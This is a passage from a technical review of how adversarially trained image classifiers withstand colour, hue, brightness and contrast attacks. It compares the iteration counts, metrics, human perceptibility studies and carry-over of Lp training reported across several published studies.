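| Noise | 32.2% | 30.6% | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| ReColorAdv, RGB | 77.0% | 74.9% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| ReColorAdv, CIELUV | 55.4% | 50.6% | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| ReColorAdv and noise | 12.7% | 8.9% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| ReColorAdv, StAdv and noise | 3.7% | 2.2% | 8.1% | 5.7% |

For TRADES, the extra iterations barely change accuracy under noise alone but lower it by 5.6 points under CIELUV recolouring. Under the three-part attack, accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, but that is 30% of the images still classified correctly with fewer iterations. Laidlaw and Feizi give no results beyond 300 iterations, so the accuracies might fall further.

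The optimiser's settings suggest another reason why short runs are weak. Adam usually changes each number by at most about its learning rate per step, and the learning rate here is 0.001. A colour therefore takes about 60 steps to reach the CIELUV limit of 0.06 and about 100 to reach the RGB limit of 0.1, so a run of 100 iterations leaves little time to adjust the map afterwards. The 20-step tests by Dai and colleagues would need a much larger step size to reach the limit.

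A short test attack can also overstate the robustness of a model trained against equally short attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi trained one network on recolouring and noise together, with 100 iterations per attack. Its accuracy under noise alone was 21.4% when the test attack ran for 100 iterations and 7.5% when it ran for 300.

More iterations don't help if every run gets stuck in the same place. Restarting from several random points helps, as long as the tester counts an image as robust only if every run fails. When Hsiung and colleagues compared their gradient search with a grid search, they gave the gradient search five restarts of ten steps for each of five components, or 250 steps in total. A grid with ten values per component has 100,000 points.

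Random search works well when the attacker controls only one or two numbers. Suppose 0.5% of hue and saturation shifts would fool the model on a certain image. The chance that 1,000 independent random shifts all fail is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1%. Ten gradient steps could easily miss the same small region. A gradient is far more useful than random draws for ReColorAdv's map, which has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers.

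Small implementation details can matter as much as the type of search. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one ImageNet-100 model with PPGD, using the same LPIPS limit but two methods of projecting the image back within that limit. Accuracy was 45.2% with one method and 28.7% with the other.

AutoAttack removes much of this variation for Lp attacks, but there is no equally accepted standard suite for colour attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' tables use AutoAttack for the L-infinity and L2 columns but a single attack for ReColorAdv, so the recolouring accuracies come from a less thorough test.

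In Hsiung and colleagues' tests under L-infinity noise, switching from 20 steps of PGD to AutoAttack lowered their Madry model's accuracy by 4.3 points. The accuracy of two models trained on LPIPS-limited attacks fell from 41.2% to 30.2% and from 41.9% to 28.8%, which reversed their ranking. Accuracies measured under a single colour attack could be too high by similar amounts, and the error could differ between models.

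A simple colour suite could combine a fine grid over hue, a random search over hue and saturation, and ReColorAdv with several restarts and two losses. An image would count as robust only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

### Transfer, targets and the choice of test images

Bhattad and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network only with transferred cAdv images, which succeeded 10% to 19% of the time. *SCOOTER* later ran cAdv and two other colour attacks directly on an ImageNet ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. cAdv succeeded on 30.8% of images, Natural Color Fool on 92.2%, and Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation attack on 14.2%.

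A transferred attack can make a network look more robust than it is. In Yuan and colleagues' transfer test of Natural Color Fool, three adversarially trained networks kept 50% to 55% of their clean accuracy, while the ResNet-50 kept about 8% under the direct attack. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the transfer test missed much of the weakness.

Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack fooled their standard VGG16 on 94% of correctly classified images when any wrong label counted as success, but in 35.4% of attempts when it had to produce a specific wrong label. The cAdv transfer rates probably reflect the stricter goal, while the *SCOOTER* rates count any error.

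The 14.2% success rate for Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation attack is surprisingly low. Hsiung and colleagues changed only the hue, in ten gradient steps, and fooled a Madry-trained ImageNet ResNet-50 on 39.9% of the images it had classified correctly. Hosseini and Poovendran's search is longer and less restricted, so it should do at least as well on the same model and images.

The most likely explanation is the choice of images. *SCOOTER* used 2,966 validation images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence, that showed a single ImageNet object and that had no visible editing. Such images are probably harder to attack than ordinary ones, so the three *SCOOTER* success rates would probably be higher over the whole validation set. The models also differed, though both were L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 networks.

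Image selection can also raise clean accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 scored 92.5% on Yuan and colleagues' 1,000 clean images, but 76.1% in Hsiung and colleagues' tests.

### Converting a success rate into robust accuracy

If the attack success rate s counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy is R = A(1 − s), where A is clean accuracy.

Hsiung and colleagues report both measures, so their tables allow a check. Their Madry model on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 87.0%, and AutoAttack succeeds on 43.4% of the images it gets right:

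$$R = 87.0\% \times (1 - 0.434) = 49.2\%$$

This is exactly the robust accuracy in their table.

For the hue attack, with a success rate of 19.3%, the formula gives 70.2%, but the reported figure is 70.8%. Rounding is too small to explain the difference. The formula assumes that an image the model got wrong before the attack stays wrong, and a change of hue can occasionally correct a mistake. If c is the share of originally misclassified images that the model gets right after the attack, then

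$$R = A(1-s) + (1-A)\,c$$

With the reported numbers, c is about 5%. The formula also gives slightly low values for rotation, brightness and contrast, which fits this explanation. The error is small here, but it grows when clean accuracy is low or when an attack often corrects the classifier's mistakes.

Some papers define "success rate" differently. In Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptibility study, it is 100% minus robust accuracy, so it includes images the model misclassified before the attack. For the model trained on ReColorAdv, the success rate is 30.8% at the medium limit, and the robust accuracy in another table is 69.3%. The model's clean accuracy is 90.1%, so the attack fools it on (90.1 − 69.3)/90.1 = 23% of the images it first classified correctly.

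### Whether people would still give the same label

An attack succeeds only if the original label is still correct for the attacked image. *SCOOTER* formally defines success by three conditions: most people give the attacked image the same label as the original, the model gives it a different one, and people rate attacked images about as real as unmodified ones. The study tests how real the images look but does not ask anyone to name the object.

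The team recruited people online and screened them for colour-blindness and for understanding the task. Each of the 346 participants whose answers counted rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, shown one at a time in random order. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The team also included six items to check whether participants were paying attention.

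The team used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference without proving that there is none. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by less than 0.2 points.

| Colour attack | Participants | Average rating, real | Average rating, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
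| cAdv | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

All three colour attacks and all three diffusion attacks in the study failed, all by a wide margin except AdvPP, a diffusion attack with a much smaller gap of 1.11. Natural Color Fool fooled the model most often, and its images looked the least real to people.

These ratings are hard to reconcile with Bhattad and colleagues' study, where people picked the cAdv₄ image as the real one almost half the time. Several differences could explain this. The *SCOOTER* participants had no three-second limit, and their instructions told them to treat unnatural colouring as a sign of editing. The *SCOOTER* images also had to fool an L-infinity-trained model, and *SCOOTER* suggests that a robust model may force an attack to make more obvious changes. If that is right, human ratings of images made against standard models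 do not apply to images made against Lp-trained models.

An image can look edited and still keep its label, as a purple car does. Most of the recoloured images probably keep theirs because the shapes stay recognisable, but some classes depend on colour. The example picture in *SCOOTER* shows a green lizard, which is a separate ImageNet class, and Natural Color Fool recolours it an unrealistic red. Someone who saw only the attacked picture could reasonably name a different lizard.

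None of the five accuracies in the opening table is reported with labels from independent viewers. Such labels would make the figures simple to correct. If an attack fools a model on 40% of images, and people still give the original label to 90% of those, the valid success rate is 36%. Song et al. and Dunn et al. collected such labels for generated images, so the method is practical.

### Whether different attacks rank models the same way

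Even if absolute accuracies are not comparable, different tests might agree on which models are the most robust. Hsiung and colleagues checked this for the ten best L-infinity models for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. They ranked the models under AutoAttack and under their composite attack, with and without L-infinity noise. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

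where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation between model rankings under the composite attack and under AutoAttack was 0.36 when the composite attack applied its components in random order and 0.38 when it used a scheduled order. With ten models and a correlation of 0.38, a typical model moves about three places between the two rankings. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that testing only Lp changes may give an incomplete and biased picture of robustness.

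The correlation of 0.38 is too uncertain to show how far the rankings disagree. It is based on only ten models, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. These are also the ten best models on the leaderboard, so many of them probably have similar accuracies, and small differences can reorder them.

A bigger problem is that the rankings from the two versions of the composite attack have a correlation of only 0.16, though the paper does not make clear whether this includes the noise component. If both versions are noisy measurements of the same kind of robustness, neither could be expected to have a correlation much above 0.4 (the square root of 0.16) with any other test. The observed correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 are close to that limit, so they may be low more because the composite ranking is unstable than because the two kinds of robustness really differ. Repeating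 the comparison with more models, covering a wider range of accuracies, would help to settle this.

### What a comparable evaluation has to state

A reader can compare two colour results only if both papers give the following information:

- **The model:** its architecture, training method, norm and training limit, with a standard model of the same architecture tested in the same way. Results from several training runs would show how much is chance.
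- **The allowed change:** the colour space, the limit for each channel in ordinary units, and what happens to values that pass the end of the scale. Accuracy at several limits is more useful than accuracy at one.
- **Visibility:** how often people notice the change at each limit, measured on images made against the model in question. An LPIPS value needs the name of the network that computed it.
- **The search:** the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the stopping rule. Accuracy at two or more search lengths shows whether the attack has finished improving, and a random search with the same number of tries is a cheap check on the gradients.
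- **The attacker's access and goal:** whether the attack was optimised on the tested model, and whether any wrong label counts.
- **The images and the counting:** how many images there were, how the researchers chose them, and both clean and robust accuracy on the same set.
- **The label:** how often independent viewers still give the successful images their original label.

The 54.5% result meets several of these requirements, including a direct attack and a standard model of the same architecture for comparison. However, the paper calls the CIFAR-10 limit "original" without naming the colour space. The limit is probably 0.06 in CIELUV, which is a much harder test than the RGB version.

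## How much Lp robustness carries over

Carry-over is the robustness to a colour, texture or attribute attack that a model gains from Lp training. It is large under ReColorAdv, where an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model keeps about 63% of its clean accuracy and a standard model keeps almost none. Under whole-image hue shifts it is negative, with the L-infinity-trained model keeping about 81% and the standard model 86%. The size of the carry-over, and sometimes its sign, depends on how one measures it.

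### Three tests

Take three models from the same study, under the same attack. Let A be clean accuracy and R robust accuracy, with the subscript L for the Lp-trained model, S for the standard model and T for a model trained on the attack itself. Three measures of carry-over are then

$$\text{gain} = R_L - R_S \qquad \text{retained fraction} = \frac{R_L}{A_L} \qquad \text{relative accuracy} = \frac{R_L}{R_T}$$

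The gain shows whether Lp training improved accuracy under attack. The retained fraction adjusts for differences in clean accuracy, but it means little unless compared with the standard model's fraction, R_S/A_S. Relative accuracy shows how close Lp training comes to training on the attack. The *MultiRobustBench* scores of Dai and colleagues are relative accuracy times 100, which they call the competitiveness ratio.

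The accuracies in the ReColorAdv rows below come from Laidlaw and colleagues, and those in the other rows come from Hsiung and colleagues. Hsiung and colleagues used all six components of their composite attack to train their attack-trained model.

| Attack and Lp-trained model | Gain, in points | Retained, Lp-trained | Retained, standard | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, CIFAR-10, L-infinity | +54.1 | 63% | 0.4% | 84% |
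| ReColorAdv, CIFAR-10, L2 | +53.1 | 63% | 0.4% | 82% |
| ReColorAdv, ImageNet-100, L-infinity | +35.1 | 46% | 3% | 54% |
| ReColorAdv, ImageNet-100, L2 | +28.8 | 41% | 3% | 45% |
| Hue, CIFAR-10, L-infinity | −11.0 | 81% | 86% | 87% |
| Hue, ImageNet, L-infinity | −12.8 | 61% | 67% | 75% |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10, L-infinity | −9.2 | 97% | 99% | 105% |
| Brightness, CIFAR-10, L-infinity | −15.1 | 89% | 97% | 96% |
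| Contrast, CIFAR-10, L-infinity | −13.8 | 92% | 98% | 100% |

A high relative accuracy is evidence that Lp robustness carries over only if the standard model's is much lower. On CIFAR-10, Lp-trained models have a relative accuracy of 87% under hue shifts and 84% under ReColorAdv. But the standard model's is 101% under hue shifts, so Lp-trained models do worse there than the standard one. Under the saturation attack, the L-infinity model beats the attack-trained one but still scores 9 points below the standard model.

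The denominator also depends on how the comparison network is trained and tested. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-iteration version of ReColorAdv. It scored 86.6% when the test attack also ran for ten iterations and 39.1% when it ran for 100. A variant of the same training raised the second figure to 72.9%. An Lp-trained model could look excellent or mediocre depending on which of these networks it is compared with.

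The retained fraction, in turn, makes models with low clean accuracy look better than they are. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" retains 100% of its 10% accuracy under any attack. Among the perceptually trained (PAT) models that Laidlaw and colleagues tested against ReColorAdv, one retains 94% of its clean accuracy and another retains 86%, but the second classifies more recoloured images correctly (71.0% against 67.5%).

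The gain depends on how much accuracy the standard model loses under the attack. Under the hue attack, the standard CIFAR-10 model falls only from 95.2% to 81.8%, so even a model with the same clean accuracy and perfect resistance to hue shifts could gain at most 13.4 points. Under ReColorAdv, the possible gain is more than 94 points. The smaller limit under hue shifts can't explain why the carry-over there is negative.

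### How much of the deficit is lower clean accuracy

Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the Lp-trained models' deficit under these shifts. To see how large that part is, one can split the deficit in two:

$$R_S - R_L = (A_S - A_L)\,\frac{R_S}{A_S} \;+\; A_L\left(\frac{R_S}{A_S} - \frac{R_L}{A_L}\right)$$

The first part is what the Lp-trained model would lose if it retained the same fraction as the standard model. The second part comes from retaining less. In percentage points, the accuracies of Hsiung and colleagues give:

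| Attack and model | Total deficit | From lower clean accuracy | From retaining less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10, Madry | 11.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Brightness, CIFAR-10, Madry | 15.1 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Contrast, CIFAR-10, Madry | 13.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Contrast, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 20.6 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Hue, ImageNet, Madry | 12.8 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the hue deficit and about half of the brightness deficit. The remaining deficit is small for hue, but it is consistent. Hsiung and colleagues tested seven L-infinity-trained models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN under hue, saturation, brightness and contrast attacks. In all 28 combinations of model and attack, the attack succeeded on a larger share of initially correctly classified images for the L-infinity-trained model than for the standard model of the same architecture. These results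 are not independent, since several models are compared with the same standard model, but chance is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern.

The split may understate the second part. An Lp-trained model misclassifies more of the difficult images before the attack begins, so the images it gets right are probably easier on average. A standard network whose training was stopped early, at the same clean accuracy as the Lp-trained one, would be a fairer control. Zhang and Zhu used such a network in their texture tests, but the hue studies have no equivalent.

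### Whether small recolourings fall inside the Lp ball

Most of the images ReColorAdv produces fall outside the limits used in Lp training. The RGB version of the attack can move each channel by about 25 levels, while the usual L-infinity ball for CIFAR-10 allows 8. Only about 3% of the allowed shifts for a single colour, (8/25.5)³, lie inside the ball, and an optimiser is likely to use the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues measured Lp distances on ImageNet-100 and found that they differ vastly between types of attack. They concluded that Lp training would need a huge limit to cover them all, which would ruin the model's performance.

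Robustness to ordinary noise fades quickly outside the training ball. An L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 that Dai and colleagues tested in 2022 kept 47.5% accuracy at 8/255, its training limit, and 28.1% at 12/255. Yet Laidlaw and Feizi's L-infinity-trained network kept 74.9% under ReColorAdv's RGB recolouring with a limit of 25/255, so distance from the original image can't fully explain how much robustness carries over. A colour map has to change equal colours in the same way, so it probably does less damage than noise of the same size that can change each pixel separately, and a model with some resistance to noise can withstand more of it. The recolouring attack is still strong enough to reduce a standard network to 5.9%.

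Hue shifts go much further outside the ball, often by more than 100 levels in a channel. As expected at that distance, Lp training no longer helps. Lack of overlap with the ball can explain why the benefit disappears, but not why the Lp-trained models do worse than the standard ones, so something else must cause that deficit.

Laidlaw and colleagues' PAT models were trained on a wider variety of small changes, which helped against small recolourings but had no visible benefit against large ones. Under ReColorAdv, which makes small recolourings, the better of the two PAT models beats the L-infinity model by 16.5 points. Hsiung and colleagues ran their hue attack, which makes larger changes, on the same PAT model. It kept 64.3% accuracy, 6.5 points less than their Madry model.

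### What the generalisation bounds explain

Dai and colleagues gave the problem a formal treatment in 2022. They call the set of changes used in training the source, S, and the set the attacker really uses the target, T, and they assume that T contains all of S. For recolouring, T would be the Lp ball together with all the allowed recolourings. They split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and define the variation of h over a set N as

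$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)} \|h(u) - h(v)\|_2\Big]$$

This is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. Their theorem limits how much the expected worst-case loss can rise from source to target:

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T)$$

σ limits how fast the class scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and the variation is 0.3, the loss can rise by at most 0.6. The bound holds because the difference in loss is at most ρ times the difference in scores, which is at most σ times the difference in features, and no two allowed images differ in features by more than the maximum.

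A tighter version replaces the variation with a distance from T to S, which is the largest distance in feature space between any image in T and its nearest image in S. This is a better way to think about overlap than counting pixel levels, because a recoloured image can lie far outside the Lp ball and still be harmless if the network represents it almost exactly like some image inside. The paper's plots of how variation grows from source to target cover Lp and StAdv attacks but not recolouring, so it is not yet known whether ReColorAdv's images have such close neighbours inside the ball while hue-shifted images don't.

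The bounds are poor numerical predictions, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. For one L-infinity-trained ResNet-18, they estimated an upper limit of 12.85 on the loss under noise of 16/255, but the true loss was 2.44. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, so a limit of 12.85 rules out almost nothing. In two other cases the true loss slightly exceeded the estimated limit, which is impossible under the theorem, so the constants they estimated from trained networks must have been too small.

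In their 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues dropped the assumption that one set of changes contains the other. Write d₁(x) and d₂(x) for the furthest that each of two attacks can move the network's class scores for image x, and M for the limit on how fast the loss can change. The difference between the losses under the two attacks is then at most

$$\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\big) + D$$

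where D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images n grows. A defender who knows only the Lp attack can reduce only the Lp term. If recolouring moves the scores a long way, the other term stays large and the bound promises little.

Both papers draw the same practical lesson, which is to penalise movement of the features or scores during training. This can be tested directly, and Dai and colleagues did so with five L-infinity-trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10:

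| Penalty added to L-infinity training | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | ReColorAdv | Retained fraction, ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 66% |
| Distance between any two images in the ball | 82.6% | 51.5% | 62.1% | 75% |
| Distance between clean and attacked image | 83.2% | 51.5% | 61.0% | 73% |
| Distance between clean image and one with uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 70.0% | 90% |
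| Distance between clean image and one with Gaussian noise | 80.7% | 46.1% | 70.5% | 87% |

Every penalty raised accuracy under recolouring, although none used recoloured images. The architecture and the attack stayed the same and only the penalty changed, so this comparison comes closest to measuring a cause of carry-over. The gains of five or six points in the second and third rows are no larger than the difference between two apparently identical runs in the same paper, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The 14-point gains from random noise are stronger evidence. With L2 training, the same four penalties raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 33.7% to between 49.0% and 60.2%.

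### Changing pixels or moving them

Lp robustness carries over only slightly to StAdv, which moves pixels, whereas Lp noise and ReColorAdv change their values in place. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity model of Laidlaw and colleagues has a relative accuracy of 9% under StAdv, compared with 84% under ReColorAdv. On ImageNet-100, they found only partial overlap between the images vulnerable to L2 noise and those vulnerable to StAdv. The defended models in *MultiRobustBench* also perform worst against attacks that move pixels, and Dai and colleagues report a best competitiveness ratio of 38.5 against elastic distortion.

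Whether an attack moves pixels is a weak predictor of which model will do better. The results for hue and rotation don't fit the idea that Lp training protects against changes to pixel values but not positions, though the preceding results do. A hue shift leaves every pixel in place, yet Lp training makes models worse against it. On CIFAR-10, the rotation attack of Hsiung and colleagues succeeds on 8.0% of images for the standard ResNet-50 and 9.3% for the Madry one, a far smaller difference than for brightness. On ImageNet, the gap is larger for rotation than for brightness.

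The number of parameters the attacker can adjust may matter more. StAdv and ReColorAdv adjust hundreds or thousands, enough to find weaknesses peculiar to a standard network, which Lp training is good at removing. Rotation and hue attacks adjust one each. This is conjecture, and Hosseini and Poovendran's attack is a problem for it. That attack adjusts only two parameters, both over a very wide range, and it defeated the standard network and the Madry network almost equally.

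### Spatial frequency

Any change to an image is a sum of patterns, some that vary slowly across the picture (low frequency) and others that vary from one pixel to the next (high frequency). In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and others argued that adversarial training makes networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions and less robust to low-frequency ones, such as fog and changes in contrast.

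If they are right, brightness should be a bad case for Lp-trained models. It adds the same number to every pixel, which is the lowest frequency there is. Contrast should be bad too, since multiplying an image by a constant adds a scaled copy of the image to itself, and photographs consist mostly of slowly varying patterns. The deficits in Hsiung and colleagues' tables agree. So does a comparison among their three L-infinity-trained WideResNet-34 networks, one of which used friendly adversarial training, a variant with milder attacks:

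| Training | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Success rate, brightness | Success rate, contrast | Success rate, hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 19.7% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 51.5% | 17.3% | 13.4% | 22.2% |
| TRADES | 52.5% | 18.2% | 16.9% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.2% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 21.5% |

Brightness and contrast attacks succeed more often on networks that are more robust to L-infinity noise. However, this comparison includes only three adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard, each with its own training recipe, so differences in data augmentation could contribute to the trend. Hsiung and colleagues also did not measure the frequencies of their perturbations.

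The pattern does not hold for hue. The network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy is the least vulnerable of the three, and all three are close to the standard network in vulnerability. A hue shift changes whole regions of colour, so it probably acts mostly at low frequencies, but the size and direction of the change vary from object to object.

Another ReColorAdv result is hard to reconcile with the frequency explanation. In a 2025 experiment by Dai and colleagues, penalising sensitivity to Gaussian noise, most of which is high-frequency, raised accuracy under ReColorAdv by 14 points. If recolouring were mainly a low-frequency change, the explanation would predict no benefit or even harm. Much of ReColorAdv's effect may be high-frequency, because a flexible colour map can exaggerate the difference between two similar shades that alternate across a texture. Splitting ReColorAdv's perturbations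 into low and high frequencies and applying each half separately to a standard and an Lp-trained network would test this.

Brightness and contrast are therefore the cases where frequency is a good candidate for the cause. For hue and ReColorAdv it remains a guess.

### L-infinity against L2, and Madry training against TRADES

In Laidlaw and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison on CIFAR-10, robustness from L-infinity and L2 training carries over about equally well, with differences of no more than about two percentage points on all three tests. On ImageNet-100, L-infinity training does better on all three. In 2025 tests by Dai and colleagues, an L-infinity-trained WideResNet beat the L2-trained one on seven of ten attacks outside the Lp family, including ReColorAdv, although its clean accuracy was 5.6 points lower. The L2 model did better on JPEG, Wood and Glitch. Dai and colleagues trained their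 L2 model with half the perturbation limit that Laidlaw and colleagues used for theirs on CIFAR-10, so the size of the limit may matter more than the norm.

The 6.1-point lead of TRADES over Madry training under ReColorAdv comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who describe their CIFAR-10 networks as ResNet-50s. But their TRADES model has the same clean accuracy (84.9%) and AutoAttack accuracy (52.5%) as the TRADES WideResNet-34 that Hsiung and colleagues took from a public leaderboard. If it is the same network, the TRADES and Madry models have different architectures, and that difference may explain most of the lead.

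Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against L-infinity and L2 attacks in 2022, but their recolouring results can't settle the question. They count an image as correct only if the model withstands both ReColorAdv and the attack used in training. For the L-infinity networks, the result equals the accuracy under L-infinity noise to two decimal places (47.47% for Madry training and 49.15% for TRADES), so it adds no information about colour. Some of the figures are also impossible, because accuracy under both attacks can't exceed accuracy under one of them, yet one L2-trained network scores 67.30% under both and 60.07% under ReColorAdv alone.

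Hsiung and colleagues' Madry and TRADES models have different architectures, but one can compare each with its own standard model. Under the hue attack, the retained fraction is 4.5 points lower than the standard model's for Madry and 3.2 points lower for TRADES. The gaps are 6.6 points for Madry and 13.9 for TRADES under contrast changes, and 8.2 and 12.7 under brightness changes. TRADES may therefore be a worse choice where lighting varies, though this comparison covers only one network of each kind.

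### Whether more Lp robustness brings more carry-over

Lp-trained models are more robust than standard models to both L-infinity attacks and ReColorAdv. Among Lp-trained models, however, the two kinds of robustness are much less closely related. Of the five networks that Dai and colleagues trained with and without penalties, the two with the lowest L-infinity accuracy have the highest accuracy under ReColorAdv. The same pattern holds for L2 accuracy in their five L2-trained networks. These networks differ by design, so they don't represent models in general, but they show that a defender can trade Lp robustness for robustness to recolouring. Hsiung and colleagues also found only weak rank correlations between robustness to AutoAttack and robustness to their composite attack, though they compared only ten models.

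*MultiRobustBench* covers a wider range of attacks. Dai and colleagues found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 usually had higher competitiveness ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although earlier research had found that larger networks are more robust to the Lp attack used in training. They suspect that large networks overfit to that attack. For perceptually trained networks, adding a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio but not the worst-case ratio, while training for longer raised the average and lowered the worst case.

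These averages are an imperfect measure of carry-over to colour attacks. Three of the nine attack types are themselves Lp attacks, which Lp-trained models were trained to resist, and ReColorAdv is the only colour attack. Dai and colleagues consider whole-image hue shifts weaker than attacks such as ReColorAdv, which they describe as optimising over pixels. That is correct for standard models and short searches, but Hosseini and Poovendran's whole-image shifts reduced a Madry network's accuracy to 8.4%, far below any result for an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model under ReColorAdv alone. A benchmark without such shifts omits the attacks against which Lp training has no effect or reduces robustness.
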